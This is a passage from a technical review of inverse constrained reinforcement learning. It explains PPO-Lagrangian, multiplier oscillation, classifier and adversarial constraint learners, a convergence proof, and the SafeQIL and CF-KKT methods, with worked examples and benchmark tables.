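The constraint update treats trajectories from the learned policy as if they came from the best policy the current constraint permits. In practice, the policy step only approximates that best policy, and each update to the constraint network changes the optimization problem. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) compares four ICRL methods, three of which use PPO-Lagrangian for the policy step.

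### PPO-Lagrangian

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a method from 2017 for training a neural network policy in small, cautious steps. PPO-Lagrangian adds a constraint by charging the policy for its cost. If $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy, the method looks for a solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \alpha\big).$$

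The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost $c$. When $\lambda$ is fixed, the problem is unconstrained, and the policy maximizes the adjusted reward $r - \lambda c$.

1. Run the current policy and record the reward and cost of each step, using the constraint function for the cost.
2. Estimate two advantages for each action. The reward advantage $A^r$ is the extra reward that follows the action, compared with the policy's average from the same state. The cost advantage $A^c$ is the same comparison for cost. Two value networks estimate the averages.
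3. Combine them into $A = A^r - \lambda A^c$, and make actions with a positive $A$ more likely.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the policy's expected cost is above the budget, and lower it if the cost is below.

The third step maximizes PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the recorded actions:

$$\min\big[\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa)\,A\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the value in Gaurav and colleagues' experiments, an action with a probability of 0.6 and a positive advantage gains nothing more from the update once its probability passes 0.66. This matters because the advantages describe the old policy and become unreliable as the new one moves away from it. The objective also includes a bonus for entropy, which keeps the policy from settling on one action too early.

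The two-route example shows how the multiplier works. Route A earns 2 and crosses region X, and route B earns 1 and avoids it. Suppose the network currently gives X a feasibility of 0.1, so that crossing it costs 0.9, and every other step costs nothing. The policy takes A 60% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.54. With a budget of 0.05, a multiplier of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.5, the update is

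$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; 0.8 + 0.5 \times (0.54 - 0.05)\big) = 1.045.$$

The policy's average reward is 1.6, so A's reward advantage is 0.4 and B's is −0.6. Their cost advantages are 0.36 and −0.54.

| Multiplier | Combined advantage of A | Combined advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| 1.045 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 1.29 | −0.06 | 0.10 |

A and B are equally good when the multiplier is $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. After one update the multiplier is still below this value, so A remains slightly better and the policy keeps exceeding the budget. A second update of the same size raises the multiplier to 1.29, and training begins to favor B.

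The signs in the pseudocode from Liu and colleagues' benchmark paper are worth checking before use. The PPO-Lagrangian version adds $\lambda$ times the cost advantage and lowers $\lambda$ when the policy is over budget, which works only if $\lambda$ is negative. The grid-world version subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost but also lowers $\lambda$ when the policy is over budget. As printed, that would weaken the penalty when it needs to be stronger.

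### Why the budget is small but not zero

A sigmoid output assigns some cost to every action, so a policy with a budget of zero would always exceed it, and the multiplier would keep rising. Eventually the reward would hardly matter, and training would favor an action with a cost of 0.001 over one with a cost of 0.002, even though the difference is meaningless. With a small positive budget, the multiplier can stop rising once the policy's cost is within the budget.

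The smallest budget a policy can meet depends on the length of the task. If the network rates every step 99.9% feasible, a run of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 1 without discounting, and about 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.99. No policy could meet a budget of 0.01 in either case. In their survey, Liu and colleagues define a hard constraint as one whose budget equals the lowest cost of any trajectory. With a sigmoid network, that cost is a small positive number that changes whenever the network does, so no fixed budget matches it exactly.

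Gaurav and colleagues ran the method of Anwar and colleagues as a baseline with a budget of 0, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They chose a budget of 0.99 for their own method on grid worlds, to disallow any state with a cost of 1. However, the budget limits the average cost, so a policy that enters such a state once in each of 99 runs out of 100, and has no other costs, still satisfies it. They used budgets of 30 and 50 in a pole-balancing task, because the cart could start inside a costly region and needed time to leave it.

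### Moving the policy back within the budget

Gaurav and colleagues also developed a policy step that has no multiplier. It alternates between two updates of the policy's weights $w$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta_1 \nabla_w \max\big(0,\, J_c(\pi_w) - \alpha\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta_2 \nabla_w L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\pi_w).$$

Gaurav and colleagues update the policy in two steps. The first, which they call feasibility projection, does nothing while the policy is within the budget. When the policy is over budget, this step makes each action less likely in proportion to the cost that followed it, and repeats until the expected cost is within the budget. The second is an ordinary PPO step on the reward alone. They left the cost out of it because the cost gradient would interfere with PPO's.

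In the two-route example, projection lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to about 0.056, where the expected cost equals the budget of 0.05. The PPO step then raises it again because A has the higher reward. With clipping at 10%, the probability rises to roughly 0.061 and the expected cost to 0.055. The policy therefore stays near the limit and can end a round slightly above it. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that feasibility isn't guaranteed after the PPO step, but report that it held approximately in their training runs. The update also may not be a projection in the strict sense, since it may not find the nearest policy that satisfies the budget.

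The argument for this design is that multipliers tend to oscillate, but Gaurav and colleagues demonstrated the problem only for training the constraint function. When they used a multiplier for that step on a grid world, the multiplier oscillated, and the share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint rose and then fell. They did not show a similar comparison for the policy step. They used PPO-Lagrangian in their robot and lane-change experiments to save training time, so they tested the projection step only on grids, pole balancing and one driving task.

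### Three nested problems

In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe ICRL as three optimization problems, one inside another. With $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy, and leaving out the entropy terms, their objective is

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi)\big] + \lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_E) - \alpha\big].$$

The innermost of the three nested problems is to find the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier and constraint function. The middle problem is to adjust the multiplier, and the outermost is to change the constraint function so that it penalizes the learner's behavior more and the expert's less. In principle, each problem should be solved before every update to the one around it. That would require fully training a policy for every small change in the multiplier, so practical algorithms stop solving the inner problems early.

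Even without the outer problem, the inner two can cycle instead of converging. Suppose the policy step in the two-route example always finds the best route for the current multiplier. When the multiplier is below 1.11, the policy always takes A, at a cost of 0.9, and the next update raises the multiplier by 0.425. Above 1.11, it always takes B, at zero cost, and each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.025. The policy therefore repeats a cycle of one update on A followed by 17 on B. The average cost over the cycle is exactly the budget of 0.05, but the policy on A costs 18 times the budget, and the policies on B leave it unused. The correct solution takes A about 5.6% of the time, with the multiplier at the value where both routes are equally good.

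A large entropy bonus helps prevent the cycle because it makes the policy shift gradually as the multiplier changes. With an entropy weight of 1, the policy meets the budget at a multiplier of about 4.3. With a weight of 0.01, the value in Gaurav and colleagues' PPO settings, nearly the whole shift from A to B happens in a narrow range of multipliers around 1.11, and the cycle can return.

The outer problem makes this harder by changing the correct multiplier. If a constraint update raises the feasibility of X from 0.1 to 0.5, the break-even multiplier rises from 1.11 to 2. The multiplier carried over from the previous round is then too low, and the policy crosses X more often than the new constraint permits until the multiplier has risen enough.

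Stopping at the wrong moment also gives the constraint update misleading data. If the policy step ends on A, all the new trajectories cross X, and the likelihood gradient further lowers the feasibility of X and of every harmless step leading to it. A policy that is bad at its task causes a different error. A robot that has not yet learned to run stays near its starting point, while the expert leaves quickly. The learner therefore visits that area more often than the expert does, so the update pushes the network to forbid it.

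Gaurav and colleagues found that their loop tended to diverge or cycle on one grid when the constraint update used only the latest policy. Their final method uses a weighted mixture of all the policies trained so far. In the benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues warn that multiplier methods are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate, so the learned policy may fail to match the expert's even when the learned constraint is correct. A high violation rate can therefore result from a poor policy step rather than a wrong constraint.

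Settings also greatly affect the results. When Papadopoulos and Vouros ran the method of Anwar and colleagues on a simulated task with boundaries, one configuration had an average cost of 178 and a reward of 28, while another had a cost of 34 and a reward of 8. They used the second configuration because the first trained on relatively few simulator steps.

### Attempts to make the loop steadier

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses the nested design. Its outer loop trains a classifier to separate the learner's states from the expert's, and its inner loop runs constrained reinforcement learning. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) calls oscillation an inherent drawback of the multiplier approach.

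The ordinary Lagrange multiplier adds up all past excess cost, so it stays high for a while after the policy has returned to the budget. The PID Lagrangian method, which Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020, borrows from control engineering and adds a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. The multiplier can then rise before a large excess builds up and fall sooner afterwards. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes this method as a way to dampen oscillations and keep the cost from overshooting. The paper also reports that giving the policy the current value of the constraint function as an additional input was crucial for successful training.

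Constrained policy optimization is a stricter alternative to the multiplier, but it takes more computation. It builds the constraint into each policy update, and Liu and colleagues caution that ICRL might then not finish in a reasonable time. Another option is to infer a single corrected reward and optimize it without constraints. Their later survey describes this approach as more stable but harder to transfer to new tasks.

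Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the constrained policy step in their 2026 method, SafeQIL. It learns Q-values, which estimate the total future score after taking an action in a state. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $\phi$ that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones. The score for each step is in effect

$$\phi\, r + (1-\phi)\log \phi .$$

A step with a reward of 1 scores 0.89 if $\phi$ is 0.9, and −1.97 if $\phi$ is 0.1. In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL also penalizes Q-values that exceed an estimate taken from a matching demonstrated state, so a large reward cannot easily make an unfamiliar route attractive. The policy, the Q-values and the discriminator train together on stored experience. SafeQIL has no multiplier that could oscillate, but the score still changes as the discriminator learns.

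SafeQIL had mixed results in tests on four simulated tasks, each with 40 human demonstrations and three random seeds. On a navigation task, it reduced the cost to 34, from 49 for an unconstrained agent, while two ICRL methods with their best-tuned settings had costs of about 63. On the boundary task, VICRL, which learns a distribution over possible constraints, had a cost of 5, compared with 29 for SafeQIL, at about the same reward. Both methods earned negative rewards on the other two tasks. The human demonstrators had a cost of zero on every task, and none of the methods came close to that on three of the four. The comparisons measure only final reward and cost, so they don't show whether SafeQIL needs less training.

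### Choosing where to collect samples

The ordinary loop collects samples from the states the learner policy visits. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) instead uses a separate policy for exploration. The learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities and must visit a state to find out what happens there. At every state it visits, it also observes what the expert would do. This is a strong assumption, because recorded demonstrations cover only the states the expert reached.

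The method counts how often the learner has tried each action in each state and uses these counts to bound the error in the estimated cost. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the count, so four times as many visits halve it. The first strategy, BEAR, uses this bound as a reward and trains a policy to go where the total uncertainty is greatest. It stops when the remaining error is below a target $\varepsilon$.

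BEAR explores states that no good policy would visit. The second strategy, PCSE, considers only policies that could still be optimal, given the current estimates. Their estimated cost must be within an allowance of the budget, and their reward must not be far below the best estimate, since low-reward routes provide little evidence about the constraint. PCSE must itself solve a constrained problem with two multipliers. Yue and colleagues update the multipliers in much larger steps than the policy, a standard technique that guarantees convergence in the limit under certain conditions.

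For a problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, they prove that BEAR needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound for PCSE is never larger, and can be smaller when forbidden actions are much more costly than the alternatives. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples. The factor $\sigma$ itself grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bound more than a millionfold if everything else stays the same. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what makes a problem hard than for planning an experiment.

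In tests on four small grid worlds, PCSE needed fewer samples than five other exploration strategies, including random and maximum-entropy exploration, and all six ended with similar performance. PCSE also found constraints in a maze with continuous positions, although the proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions.

### Training times

In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a run with one random seed took 2 to 4 hours in the robot environments and 10 to 12 hours in the driving environments, on a machine with a 12 GB graphics card and 16 processor cores. They used five seeds for each robot and three for each driving constraint. Testing one method on all five robots therefore takes 50 to 100 hours, and each driving constraint adds 30 to 36 hours.

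Gaurav and colleagues published average times for their own method and two baselines, MECL and the GAIL variant. The GAIL variant needs no multiplier because it adds the constraint to the reward as a penalty.

| Environment | GAIL variant | MECL | Gaurav and colleagues | Rounds in their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 7 h 15 min | 10 h 43 min | 1 h 16 min | 10 |
| Grid world B | 7 h 13 min | 10 h 37 min | 1 h 20 min | 10 |
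| Pole balancing, move right | 7 h 39 min | 15 h 56 min | 9 h 43 min | 10 |
| Pole balancing, stay in the middle | 8 h 0 min | 16 h 0 min | 7 h 40 min | 10 |
| Highway driving | 1 h 47 min | 3 h 34 min | 5 h 9 min | 3 |
| Ant robot | 2 h 8 min | 6 h 48 min | 6 h 25 min | 5 |
| HalfCheetah robot | 2 h 32 min | 7 h 28 min | 9 h 32 min | 5 |
| Highway lane change | 1 h 52 min | 32 h 20 min | 2 h 22 min | 5 |

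Gaurav and colleagues expected their method to be the slowest because every round trains a complete new policy. On the grids, each of its ten policy steps used up to 500,000 simulator steps, while MECL had 200 rounds of 10,000. Yet their method finished in about an eighth of MECL's time. They point out that the implementations differ and that machine load may have affected the times, so the table is weak evidence about which design is inherently faster.

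The two baselines, MECL and the GAIL variant, are easier to compare because Gaurav and colleagues adapted both from the same code. MECL took longer in every environment. On the robots it took about three times as long, even though it used 1.25 million simulator steps for policy training and the GAIL variant used 3.5 million, so the number of policy training steps alone cannot explain MECL's running time.

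## Other training rules: classifiers, adversaries and soft constraints

MECL updates its constraint network by maximizing a likelihood, but other methods train the same kind of network with a different rule. Anwar and colleagues built two of these as baselines, a binary classifier and the GAIL variant, which the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues renamed BC2L and GACL. Gaurav and colleagues replaced the likelihood with a limit on the expert's average cost. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method that trains the constraint without trajectories from a learner.

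### Classifying steps as expert or learner

BC2L, short for binary classifier constraint learning, labels every step of the demonstrations 1 and every step of the learner's trajectories 0. It then trains the network to predict the label by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \zeta_\theta(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log\big(1-\zeta_\theta(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The policy step is the same as in MECL: PPO-Lagrangian with a cost of $1-\zeta_\theta$.

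If a share $q$ of the demonstrations and a share $p$ of the learner's trajectories cross a region, an optimal classifier rates that region $q/(q+p)$. When the expert crosses a harmless region in 10% of runs and the learner in 20%, the rating is 0.33, so the region looks mostly forbidden. MECL's penalty would keep the rating close to 1, because the learner crosses the region less than three times as often as the expert.

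The classifier also has trouble once the learner succeeds. With respect to the network's raw output $u$, the gradients for the region are

$$\text{MECL (without its penalty): } (q-p)(1-\zeta), \qquad \text{BC2L: } q(1-\zeta) - p\,\zeta .$$

When the learner visits a region exactly as often as the expert, MECL's gradient is zero and the rating doesn't change, whereas BC2L's gradient moves the rating to 0.5. In the two-route example, a learner that has switched entirely to route B matches the expert, and the classifier then assigns a cost of about 0.5 to every step of B. No policy can meet a small budget with that cost per step, so the multiplier keeps rising.

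Liu and colleagues say that BC2L often loses identifiability because it does not use the maximum-entropy model. Under the formula $q/(q+p)$, for example, the classifier's rating of a given region changes with the learner.

### Adding the discriminator to the reward

GACL stands for generative adversarial constraint learning. GAIL, the imitation method behind it, has no task reward at all. It trains a discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the learner's and rewards the learner for fooling it. GACL keeps the discriminator and adds the known reward:

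$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \zeta_\theta(s,a).$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximizes $r'$, with no budget or multiplier. A fully allowed step has $\zeta = 1$ and no penalty. The penalty is 2.3 at $\zeta = 0.1$ and 4.6 at $\zeta = 0.01$, and it grows by another 2.3 with each further tenfold drop in $\zeta$. It has no upper limit, whereas the cost $1-\zeta$ in MECL and BC2L never exceeds 1.

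The size of the penalty at any moment depends on the discriminator's confidence, so it can fail to act as the hard constraint that Liu and colleagues describe, even though it has no upper limit. If crossing a forbidden region earns an extra 10 in reward, a rating of 0.001 subtracts only 6.9, so the learner still crosses. A multiplier would keep rising until crossing no longer increased the net reward.

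The flaw comes from training $\zeta_\theta$ as a discriminator, not from the formula for $r'$. A learner that maximizes $r'$ plus its own entropy, with an entropy weight of 1 and no discounting, takes each trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, which is the distribution that MECL's derivation assumes.

As a result, the method works poorly with imperfect experts. Suppose 20% of the demonstrations take route A, and treat each route as a single step. If the discriminator is always optimal, training settles with the learner taking A 54% of the time. The discriminator then rates A at 0.27 and B at 0.63, so A's penalty is larger by 0.85, which is less than its extra reward of 1. MECL without its penalty would settle at 20%. This fits Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which adding violations to the demonstrations hurt GACL and BC2L most and MECL least.

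The discriminator can also learn the task. GAIL can teach a robot to run without any reward for running, so its discriminator must contain information about the goal, the route and the gait as well as anything the expert avoids. Adding the true reward does not remove that information. A GACL learner may therefore behave well because the discriminator guides it along the expert's path and the "constraint" forbids everything else. When Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints from the Ant robot to other robots, agents trained under either baseline's constraint broke no rules but earned less reward than agents with no constraint.

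If the learner's steps are indistinguishable from the expert's, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and the reward for every step still falls by 0.69. In tasks that can end early, this penalty can make stopping early the better choice. In the benchmark's pole-balancing task, the cart earns only 0.1 per step on the right-hand side, so balancing there would score −0.59 per step and dropping the pole would score better. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with GACL broke the fewest rules in their driving tests but drove much worse than agents trained with the other methods.

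### Raising the cost of past policies

BC2L and GACL both compare how often the expert and the learner visit a place. The method of Gaurav and colleagues, which the survey by Liu and colleagues lists as "deep constraint correction", compares total costs instead. It keeps a set $\Pi$ of all the policies trained so far, which starts empty, and alternates between two problems. The policy step finds the best policy under the current constraint and adds it to the set:

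$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J_c(\pi)\le\alpha, \qquad \Pi \leftarrow \Pi\cup\{\pi^*\}.$$

The constraint step then solves

$$c^* = \arg\max_c\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi} J_c(\pi) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J_c(\pi_E)\le\alpha .$$

The method looks for the cost function that maximizes the lowest cost among past policies while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. If that lowest cost exceeds the budget, the cost function rules out every past policy. The constraint is soft because the expert may incur some cost.

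With a budget of 0.05, the two-route example takes three rounds. At first nothing has a cost, so the policy takes route A, and the constraint step gives region X a cost of 1. The next policy takes A 5% of the time, because that uses the whole budget and earns slightly more reward than the expert. To rule this policy out, the constraint step gives route B a cost of 0.05. The expert's cost now equals the budget, the mixed policy's cost is 0.0975, and only a policy that always takes B stays within the budget.

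The learned constraint therefore assigns a cost to harmless steps on B. This is true of soft constraints in general. Yue and colleagues prove that if some action would earn more than the expert's, the expert's total cost must have reached the budget, since otherwise the expert could have taken that action within the budget.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert. The proof makes three assumptions:

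- Rewards are never negative. This costs nothing in their setting, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.
- The number of possible policies is finite. They argue that this holds in practice because computers store network weights with limited precision.
- No other policy has the same expected reward as the expert.

The proof is by contradiction. With finitely many policies, the alternation must reach a point where nothing changes. The last policy $\pi^*$ satisfies the final constraint, so at least one policy in $\Pi$ costs no more than $\alpha$. Now suppose $\pi^*$ is not the expert's policy. The expert's policy was always permitted, so every policy in $\Pi$ earns at least as much as the expert, and by the third assumption it earns strictly more. Consider the cost function

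$$\hat c(s,a) = \frac{\alpha}{J_r(\pi_E)}\, r(s,a).$$

Under $\hat c$, the expert's cost is exactly $\alpha$ and every policy in $\Pi$ has a higher cost. The constraint step would then have found a cost function that rules out every policy in $\Pi$, which contradicts the previous step.

The function $\hat c$ is a strange constraint, because it assigns cost wherever the agent collects reward. If the agent in the two-route example collects its reward on arrival at the goal, $\hat c$ puts the whole cost at the goal and none on region X, yet it still rules out route A. The theorem therefore guarantees the right policy but not the right constraint, which is what ICRL is supposed to find.

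The second assumption gives no useful limit on training time, since in the worst case the alternation tries every policy, and a network with only 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32000}$ settings. The third assumption fails on a grid with two equally short routes. The proof also requires costs of any size, but a network with a sigmoid output cannot produce a cost above 1.

### The practical version

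The max-min problem is hard to solve with a neural network, so Gaurav and colleagues replace the policy that has the lowest $J_c$ with $\pi_{mix}$, a weighted mixture of all past policies, and maximize $J_c(\pi_{mix})$. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee.

A candidate constraint can have a high average cost over $\Pi$ even when one policy stays within budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and $\Pi$ contains two policies. One candidate constraint gives them costs of 10 and 0.9, and another gives both a cost of 4. The max-min rule picks the second candidate, which rules out both policies. The mixture rule picks the first, which has an average of 5.45 but leaves one policy permitted. With equal weights, this mistake is corrected in the example because the policy step finds the permitted policy again and adds a second copy to the mixture, which lowers the first candidate's average to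 3.93, below the second's 4. This correction isn't guaranteed in general, but it may help explain why the method converged in the reported experiments.

To keep the expert within the budget, the constraint step minimizes a penalty loss:

$$L(c) = -J_c(\pi_{mix}) + \mu \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_E)-\alpha\big).$$

The weight $\mu$ is fixed at 15, unlike a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the budget is 0.99, as in the grid world, the mixture has a cost of 6, and the expert and the mixture both cross a certain harmless cell once per run. The table shows how the loss changes if the network raises that cell's cost by 0.1.

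| Expert's cost | Loss before | Loss after | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (within the budget) | −6.00 | −6.10 | raises the cell's cost |
| 1.20 (over the budget) | −2.85 | −1.45 | lowers the cell's cost |

While the expert is within the budget, the loss does not depend on the expert, so training raises the cost of harmless shared cells. Once the expert exceeds the budget, the penalty pushes their cost back down. The expert's cost therefore tends to hover around the budget.

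The weight has to be large for the reversal to work. When the budget is exceeded, a cell's cost falls only if the mixture visits it less than $\mu$ times as often as the expert. Gaurav and colleagues tried 1.5, 15 and 150, and found 1.5 too small. At that setting, the cost of any cell that the mixture visits twice as often as the expert would keep rising.

### Discounting trajectories that look like the expert's

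Shared cells slow training on both sides of the budget, so Gaurav and colleagues try to remove expert-like behavior from the mixture. Before the main loop starts, they fit a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates probability densities, to the expert's state-action pairs. They then compute the mean and standard deviation of the negative log-probability, which is higher for less probable pairs, over the demonstrations. A pair counts as unlike the expert if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

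A trajectory's weight is the share of its pairs that are unlike the expert's. A ten-step trajectory with four such pairs gets a weight of 0.4, and one with none gets a weight of zero, so it drops out of the loss. Past policies whose trajectories have higher weights also supply more of the samples.

This filter is fairly coarse. It weights whole trajectories, so training still raises the cost of the six expert-like steps in the example along with that of the other four. If the negative log-probabilities were normally distributed, about 16% of the expert's own steps would also count as unlike the expert.

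### What the ablations found

Gaurav and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler versions on two grid worlds and two pole-balancing tasks. The version that used only the latest policy did worse on grid world A. The version that weighted all the policies equally converged more slowly than the full method on one grid world and one pole-balancing task. On the other pole-balancing task, all three versions did about equally well. Gaurav and colleagues call the overall gain from reweighting minor, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the old policies.

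Using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint step, despite its oscillation, still gave a noisy but reasonable constraint on grid world A.

In another test on the grid, the agent sometimes slipped and moved in a random direction. The constraint mean squared error, the average squared gap between the learned and true constraint, was 0.08 with no slipping, 0.02 when the agent slipped 10% of the time, 0.03 at 30%, and 0.08 again at 50%. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of states that a slipping agent visits. The learned policy matched the expert less and less closely as slipping increased, even where the constraint error was lower.

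Raising the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 on the grids also increased the error and assigned a high cost to more cells. In theory the choice of budget is arbitrary, because the cost can scale with it, but a sigmoid network cannot output more than 1. If it cannot raise the cost of forbidden cells any further, it can use up a larger budget only by assigning cost to more cells. A user who does not know the true constraint has no obvious way to pick the right budget.

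Despite these problems, the method had a lower constraint error than MECL and GACL in all six environments with a known constraint. The task was somewhat easier on the two robots, where the network received only the coordinate that the constraint depended on, but both baselines received the same input.

### Using the expert's optimality directly

All the methods so far penalize the learner for going where the expert does not, so they can forbid places the expert simply had no reason to visit. Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), uses a stricter test. It treats a place as possibly forbidden only if going there would have increased the expert's reward. It also avoids trial and error in the real environment by fitting a dynamics model to the demonstrations and exploring inside that model.

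In this method $c(s,a)$ is a score with no upper or lower limit, where positive means forbidden and negative means allowed. The method trains it with two losses. One comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem. At such a solution, any small change that would raise the reward must run into a constraint. If an expert could have earned more by moving slightly left and did not, a boundary should lie on the left. The KKT loss for a demonstrated step is

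$$\big\|\nabla \hat L_t\big\|^2 + 10\max(c,0)^2 + 0.01\,(\tilde\lambda_t\, c)^2 + 0.1\,|c|,$$

$$\hat L_t = -r + \tilde\lambda_t\, c + \tilde\nu_t^\top\big(\hat f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the learned dynamics model, and $\tilde\lambda_t$ and $\tilde\nu_t$ are multipliers for the constraint and the dynamics. The gradient term is small when the gradients of the reward and the constraint balance. The term with weight 10 penalizes the network for forbidding a demonstrated step. The term with weight 0.01 lets the constraint act only near its boundary. The last term stops the network from placing every demonstration deep inside the allowed region.

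This is an approximation, because the exact conditions link each step to its neighbors. When Zhang and colleagues used the exact conditions, training produced infinite or undefined losses on two robots and severely reduced the reward on the others.

The KKT loss looks only at demonstrated steps, so the other loss supplies examples of forbidden behavior:

1. Take a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
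2. Add random noise to the expert's actions to make 64 alternative action sequences.
3. Run each alternative through the learned dynamics model, and do the same with the expert's original actions.
4. Add up the rewards, plus an estimate of what the final state is worth.
5. Keep the alternatives that score higher than the expert's actions, and train the network to give them a positive average score.

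A short lemma justifies this rule. If the expert is optimal and the models are exact, any alternative that earns more reward than the expert must violate the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The argument requires a hard constraint, since under a soft one the alternative may only have exceeded the expert's constraint budget.

The lemma also guarantees only one violation per alternative, while the loss raises the average over all 24 steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the alternatives against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Depending on the robot, 92% to 100% of the alternatives that the method kept contained a violation, and 75% to 100% of their states were forbidden. On the worst robot, a quarter of the states that the loss pushed toward "forbidden" were therefore allowed.

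### How much the method still forbids

An ablation on the same five robots separates the effects of the two losses. The table shows what share of a set of recorded transitions each version allowed and what share the true constraint allows. The "simple labels" version combines the alternatives with a loss that only trains the network to allow demonstrated steps and keep them near the boundary.

| Robot task | True constraint | Alternatives only | Alternatives and simple labels | KKT loss only | Full method |
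|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Ant, joint speed limit | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Hopper, foot angle limit | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| HalfCheetah, wall | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The network forbade everything when trained on the alternatives alone. Training it to allow the demonstrations as well barely helped, because it could allow those and still forbid nearly everything else. The KKT loss alone was too permissive on four of the five robots. When the alternatives and the KKT loss were combined, the average gap from the true share was 0.12, compared with 0.53 for the alternatives alone and 0.23 for the KKT loss alone. Adding only the term with weight 0.01 to the simple labels changed little, so the gradient term probably prevents most of the over-restriction.

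The full method still forbade too much on all five robots, and on Hopper it allowed about half of what it should have.

The alternatives improve the ranking of states. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of forbidden above allowed states, the alternatives alone averaged 0.78, the full method 0.75 and the KKT loss alone 0.56. A good ranking is not enough for control, though. With the alternatives alone, the HalfCheetah policy never broke the rule, but its return was −3 because it could hardly do anything. With the full method, the return was 2,338.

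### Results in mazes and on robots

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT mainly with ICSDICE, the 2024 offline method that needs a second, possibly unsafe set of recordings. In four two-dimensional mazes, they divided the area where the learned and true forbidden regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. They marked the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden for every method, so these overlap ratios measure how well each method located the obstacles but not whether it forbade too much.

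Planning with the learned maps gave similar results. The share of time steps inside a real obstacle fell from 14–21% with ICSDICE to 4–9% with CF-KKT. A planner with the true map still spent up to 6% of its time inside obstacles, because its controller cut across corners.

In the robot experiments, the constraint learner received 50,000 expert transitions. Each result is the number of steps per 1,000-step episode that violated a constraint, averaged over ten seeds.

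| Robot task | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speed limit | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle limit | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, wall | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT also had a higher average return on the second and third tasks, and was safer but had a lower return on the other three. The HalfCheetah difference is uncertain, since the standard deviations are 59 and 49. The results also depend on 200,000 recorded transitions that could include violations. The constraint learner was trained only on safe demonstrations, but the final policies also trained on these transitions after the learned constraint had filtered them.

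When designers already know the form of the constraint, they can use the KKT conditions to estimate it from very little data. A related method by Zhang and colleagues used a single trajectory to place HalfCheetah's wall at −2.98, close to its true position of −3. For Ant, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well, the method placed the wall at −2.05 instead of −3.

They also tested the KKT loss, without the alternatives, against the older methods on HalfCheetah. It had fewer violations and more feasible reward (the reward earned while respecting the true constraint) than BC2L and MECL, and did about as well as GACL. The choice of HalfCheetah favored the KKT loss, because it was the only one of the five robots on which that loss alone ranked states well. The loss scored 0.98 there and between 0.38 and 0.52 on the other four.

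## Learning from few, recorded or mixed demonstrations

The methods described so far all return a single constraint function, which assigns feasibility to unvisited states in the same way as to states the expert visited many times. An unvisited state may be forbidden, or the expert may have had no reason to go there.

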